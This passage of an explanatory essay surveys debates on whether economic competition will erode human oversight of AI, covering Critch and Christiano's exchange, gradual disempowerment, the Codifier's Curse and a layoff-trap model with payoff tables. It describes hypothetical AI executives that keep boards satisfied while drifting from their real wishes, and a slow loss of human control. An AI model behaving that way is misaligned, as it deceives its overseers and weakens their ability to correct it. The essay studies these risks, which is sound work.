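Critch tells several versions of the story, all with the same ending. In one, companies automate engineering before management. In another, governments demand detailed reports, but countries with looser rules attract more of the companies and grow faster, so strict countries must relax their rules or lose importance. Critch concludes that fixing one AI system or closing one company would not be enough, and suggests reducing the competitive pressure itself.

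He explained in the discussion below the post how oversight disappears. At first, an automated chief executive meets the board regularly so that the directors can correct it. The board then decides that these check-ins make the company too slow and tells the software to act without them, even if the software warns that its decisions will match the board's wishes less closely. Every board would prefer that all companies keep the check-ins, but the boards fail to agree to do so, partly because of antitrust law.

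Suppose two firms each earn $100 million a year while both hold check-ins. A firm that drops them loses $10 million a year, because its software makes more decisions that the owners would have rejected. If its rival still holds them, the faster firm also takes $25 million of the rival's profit by closing deals sooner. One firm's yearly profit is then:

| | Rival keeps check-ins | Rival drops check-ins |
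|---|---|---|
| Firm keeps check-ins | $100 million | $75 million |
| Firm drops check-ins | $115 million | $90 million |

Each firm is better off dropping the check-ins whatever its rival does, so both drop them and end up with $90 million instead of $100 million. If speed were worth only $5 million, both would keep them. The boards regret the outcome only because the check-ins were worth more to them than they cost. In the earlier example of competition on quantity, both firms earned more once neither paid for review, so they had nothing to regret.

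### Christiano's reply

Paul Christiano, who researches AI alignment (how to make AI do what the people it works for want), disputed the story in the same discussion. He accepted that firms would automate fully and that competition would make them produce as efficiently as possible. But he said this doesn't determine who benefits, because a firm with aligned software could automate just as fully, join the same network of trades, produce just as cheaply and still use its profits as its shareholders wished. Christiano asked Critch which decision would force such a firm to act against its owners.

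In Christiano's view, the story describes badly aligned software. The software keeps a board satisfied from day to day while drifting further from what the board really wants, which he called a paradigm case of misalignment. An aligned chief executive would explain the danger to the directors and ask for their help avoiding it. If food or oxygen ran short, aligned AI would work as hard to secure them as to supply factories with electricity.

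Christiano also argued that serving human needs costs very little in competitive terms. Suppose everyone else saves 99% of their income and one person saves only 95%. He estimated that this person's share of the world's wealth would fall by about half while the economy grew 10,000-fold. The loss is smaller still if the growth rate of wealth is proportional to the savings rate:

remaining fraction of the original share = 10,000^(95/99 − 1) ≈ 69%

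The person would be about 6,900 times richer than at the start, despite spending five times the share of their income that everyone else does. Christiano thought people could live safely and well on a small share of such an economy's output. He added that taxes typically move far more than this from high savers to low savers.

Christiano did not expect the market to make AI safe by itself, because people might be happy with misaligned systems that appeared to do a good job and passed the best available audits. He and Critch disagreed mainly about what to fix. Christiano wanted more work on aligning individual systems, and Critch wanted more on helping firms and countries reach agreements.

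In his reply, Christiano does not predict that human oversight will survive. If software reliably does what its owners want, they can drop their check-ins, though they would still need to check occasionally that it remains reliable.

### Critch's answer about early advantages

Critch agreed that supporting people would cost little in the long run. He worried about the early period, when faster firms could quickly overtake firms with other priorities. He imagined two cultures that both want to preserve human values. In one, a group that puts business efficiency first builds fully automated companies, and the whole culture becomes more productive. The other culture feels threatened and lets a similar group grow. Each step is too small to alarm regulators, but together the steps shift control away from people who care about human survival.

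The advantage depends on how much oversight slows growth. Suppose two firms start out equal and reinvest all their profits. If one grows by 10% a year and its overseen rival by 9%, the overseen firm still has 48% of their combined business after ten years. If automation lets the first firm double in size every year while check-ins limit the other to 80% growth, the overseen firm has only 26%. Christiano's savings example counts the money people spend, while Critch worries about the time machines lose waiting for people. That time becomes more valuable as growth speeds up, though a firm can limit the loss by having people approve only a few important decisions.

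Critch also treated alignment as a matter of degree. He pointed out that 0.9999 multiplied by itself a million times is practically zero, so software that is almost perfectly aligned may not be good enough. This comparison applies when errors build on each other. If the errors were independent, software that got 99.99% of its decisions right would make about 100 mistakes in a million decisions.

Christiano still asked why the efficiency-first group would win, since people who care about human welfare can also invest to gain influence. Critch answered that the easiest way to do so would be to copy or invest in the efficiency-first companies, which would then cooperate with each other across borders. Christiano replied that an American manufacturer that freely shared its knowledge with Chinese rivals would lose money, so competition would discourage such cooperation. They did not settle the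 point. Critch estimated at least a 10% chance that two or more cultures will race to loosen their control over technology this century until humanity dies out, but he gave no calculation for this personal estimate.

### Gradual disempowerment

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) extend the argument to culture and government in *Gradual Disempowerment*. They believe the economy serves people largely because it needs their work. In the United States, about 60% of GDP goes to labour, and consumer spending makes up around 70%. If AI did the work, money would no longer flow mainly to workers, and firms would have less reason to make what people want. A state funded by taxes on AI profits would likewise have less reason to listen to its citizens.

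Kulveit and colleagues expect firms with strict human oversight to face "a significant competitive disadvantage", perhaps so large that they can't compete. AI would choose investments and suppliers better and faster than people, and at a scale too large and complex for people to follow. Employers must also pay taxes and meet safety standards for human workers, while few such rules apply to AI. Firms that expect to automate a job stop training people for it, which makes it harder to keep people doing it. Kulveit and colleagues conclude that those who resist pressure to reduce human involvement will eventually be replaced by those who don't.

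They also explain why people might not stop the process. Companies that profit from automation can spend some of their wealth on influencing laws and public opinion, which lets them automate further. Rising incomes could also hide the fact that people were losing their say in economic decisions. In the worse case, AI companies would outbid people for land and energy until many could no longer afford basic necessities.

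Kulveit and colleagues do not estimate how large the disadvantage would be or how quickly it would drive firms out. High-cost firms often survive for years in ordinary markets, so without these estimates it is hard to tell whether firms with human oversight would disappear or just earn less.

### Why human oversight might wear away by itself

Catalini and colleagues call the human-in-the-loop arrangement "dynamically unstable" because automation uses up the expertise that oversight needs. Automating entry-level jobs cuts the supply of new reviewers. Experienced staff also turn their knowledge into training data for the systems that will replace them, which Catalini and colleagues call the Codifier's Curse.

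A study by Brynjolfsson and colleagues, cited as evidence that firms are hiring fewer beginners, found a 16% relative fall in employment among workers aged 22 to 25 in occupations exposed to AI. The fall was concentrated where AI replaced work rather than assisting it. Suppose an industry has 1,000 qualified reviewers, loses 5% of them each year, and trains 50 new ones a year. If it trains 16% fewer, the number of reviewers gradually falls towards 840. If it trains none, half the reviewers are gone within 14 years. A fall of the size observed so far would therefore cause a shortage but would not make human oversight impossible. A shortage should also raise reviewers' pay and attract newcomers, although firms may hesitate to train people rivals can hire away.

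Catalini and colleagues think firms and governments can prevent the decline. They recommend tools that make AI's behaviour easier to check, simulated practice for beginners, and software that falls back on cautious behaviour when oversight weakens.

Oversight could also weaken without pressure from rivals if reviewers lose skill and attention. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, warn that training could then reinforce poor oversight, since developers commonly train AI on human feedback. They recommend rotating overseers and designing interfaces that make people stop and think. These measures take time and money, so competition could still discourage firms from adopting them.

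### Who would own the machines?

Kulveit and colleagues argue that ordinary competition between firms can disempower people. *Gradual Empowerment?* (2025), a post on the economics blog Marginal Revolution, objects that they never show that AIs would collude against people. It seems unlikely, for example, that AIs in China and America would work together. But their argument doesn't depend on collusion. The post makes a stronger point about ownership. If AI is cheap enough for many people to own, those owners may be able to keep each other's power in check.

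Tom Davidson argues in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* that if AI did all the work, income would go to the owners of capital, who would by default be people. An owner could keep up with any competitor by letting AI earn as much as possible without oversight. Like Christiano, Davidson therefore accepts that people may stop supervising production but doubts that all of them would lose their wealth and power as a result. He expects wealth to end up with a small group of people.

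Davidson also doubts that this small group would compete so fiercely that its own members lost control. The leaders of a few governments and AI companies would deal with each other repeatedly, which makes cooperation easier. In the example with two firms, suppose each keeps its check-ins until the other drops them, and then drops its own for good. A firm that drops its check-ins first gains $15 million in the first year and loses $10 million in every later year. It has no financial reason to do so if it values a dollar next year at 60 cents or more today. This works only if each firm can see whether its rival still holds check-ins, and if a year's lead is not enough to drive the slower firm out of business.

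Kulveit replied to Davidson that people who live on investments depend heavily on the state to protect their property. He added that owning something in name may bring little control. Britain's tax authority still collects revenue in the king's name, but the king has little say in how the government spends it. One of Kulveit's co-authors expected safe AI to perform much worse than risky AI, in which case competition could stop firms from using safe AI even if it existed. Much of the dispute is about how large that gap would be. If aligned AI is nearly as productive as any other, owners can compete without giving up what they want, but if it is much less productive, they face the same choice as the boards in Critch's story.

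Davidson then tried to make the best case for the other side and found it more convincing than he had expected. He still guessed that scenarios in which everyone loses power despite aligned AI are about a tenth as likely as an extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI.

### The AI layoff trap

*The AI Layoff Trap* (Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas, 2026) models how far competition can push layoffs beyond the level that is best for firms as a group. Workers are also customers, so a firm that replaces them with AI reduces the spending its whole industry depends on. If N identical firms share the industry's sales equally, each bears only 1/N of the loss its own layoffs cause.

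| Symbol | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| w | Wage for one task | $100 |
| c | Cost of having AI do the task | $30 |
| λ | Share of their income that workers spend in the industry | 50% |
| η | Share of lost wages that new jobs or benefits replace | 30% |
| ℓ | Spending the industry loses per automated task, λ(1 − η)w | $35 |
| k | How quickly the cost of fitting AI into the firm rises as it automates more tasks | $100 |

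Automating one more task saves w − c. It also costs k times the share of tasks that the firm has already automated, because the easiest tasks come first. Each firm counts only ℓ/N of the lost spending, while the firms as a group lose all of ℓ. If neither answer is below zero or above 100%, then

share that each firm automates = (w − c − ℓ/N) / k

share that is best for the firms jointly = (w − c − ℓ) / k

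excess automation = (ℓ/k)(1 − 1/N)

In the example, the best share for the firms jointly is 35%. The more firms there are, the further they go beyond it:

| Number of firms | Share of tasks automated | Each firm's extra profit per task, compared with no automation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 35% | $6.13 |
| 2 | 52.5% | $4.59 |
| 10 | 66.5% | $1.16 |
| Very many | 70% | $0 |

When there are very many firms, they automate twice as much as would be best for them jointly. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas derive this result from the same ratios of costs and spending, and it holds for any value of k as long as full automation isn't worthwhile. At that level, the firms gain nothing from automating, and their workers lose wages.

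Firms automate too much even when they foresee the consequences, because each firm's best choice is the same whatever the others do. If only M of the N firms agree to hold back, the excess automation shrinks to (ℓ/k)(1 − M/N), and each member can gain by cheating. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas find that a tax of ℓ(1 − 1/N) on each automated task, or $31.50 with ten firms, would solve the problem. The result depends on displaced workers losing income. If they found better-paid jobs, η would be above 100% and firms would automate too little.

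The 1/N reasoning applies to oversight when one firm's errors hurt its whole industry. Suppose an insurer's mistake makes customers distrust all insurers and costs the industry $500. If ten insurers share the loss equally, the one that made the mistake loses $50. A $2 review that catches 60% of errors then pays for itself only if more than 6.7% of decisions are wrong, compared with 0.67% if the insurer bears the whole loss.

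The layoff model's argument about lost wages mostly doesn't apply to oversight. A firm that already uses AI may employ few reviewers, so dismissing them removes little spending from the economy. Most errors also hurt particular customers or outsiders rather than rival firms, so the share of the loss that a firm bears depends more on liability than on the number of competitors. In the layoff model, a monopolist has no reason to automate too much, but it can still save money by leaving errors unchecked and letting customers bear the harm.

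In the basic model, every firm keeps an equal share of sales however much it automates, so a cautious firm misses out on savings but doesn't lose customers. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas add competition for customers in an extension where AI also produces more than a human worker. Each firm then automates further to take sales from its rivals, but none gains sales because they all do the same.

### What has to be true for oversight to disappear

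Competition could remove human oversight from the whole economy only if firms that keep it continue to have higher costs than firms that drop it. That may happen in office work, where review makes up a growing share of the cost as AI improves. But Waymo's remote agents add less than a dollar to the cost of a ride, so a rival would gain little by removing them.

For competition to push human oversight out of the whole economy, selection against higher-cost firms must also be strong in most industries. A difference of about 3% in trading costs helped move the whole market for Bund futures to another exchange, but factories with much larger disadvantages stay open. Some industries could therefore keep human oversight long after others had dropped it.

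The process is harmful only if firms don't pay for the damage they cause. Liability can make them pay for ordinary errors, but no firm could cover a disaster on the scale Critch describes.

Finally, governments would have to fail to impose a common rule. Carl Shulman, another researcher who replied to Critch, thought this unlikely if AI is aligned well enough to warn leaders honestly. He argued that a handful of governments could force a slowdown, and that they would have the same interest in survival that has kept them from using nuclear weapons against each other. Critch was less confident that rival powers would avoid a race.

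Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, criticises Kulveit and colleagues for describing only the forces that speed the process up. He expects people to organise against AI, perhaps before the most advanced systems arrive, and thinks such conflicts could slow or reverse its spread. Some small-scale resistance has already occurred, such as the union's fight against job cuts at the Commonwealth Bank of Australia. Jedlička doesn't estimate how likely opposition is to succeed, so his argument makes the outcome less certain but doesn't show that people would keep control. A national rule could also fail if production moved abroad, as in Critch's version with competing countries, unless the government applied the same rule to everything sold in its market.
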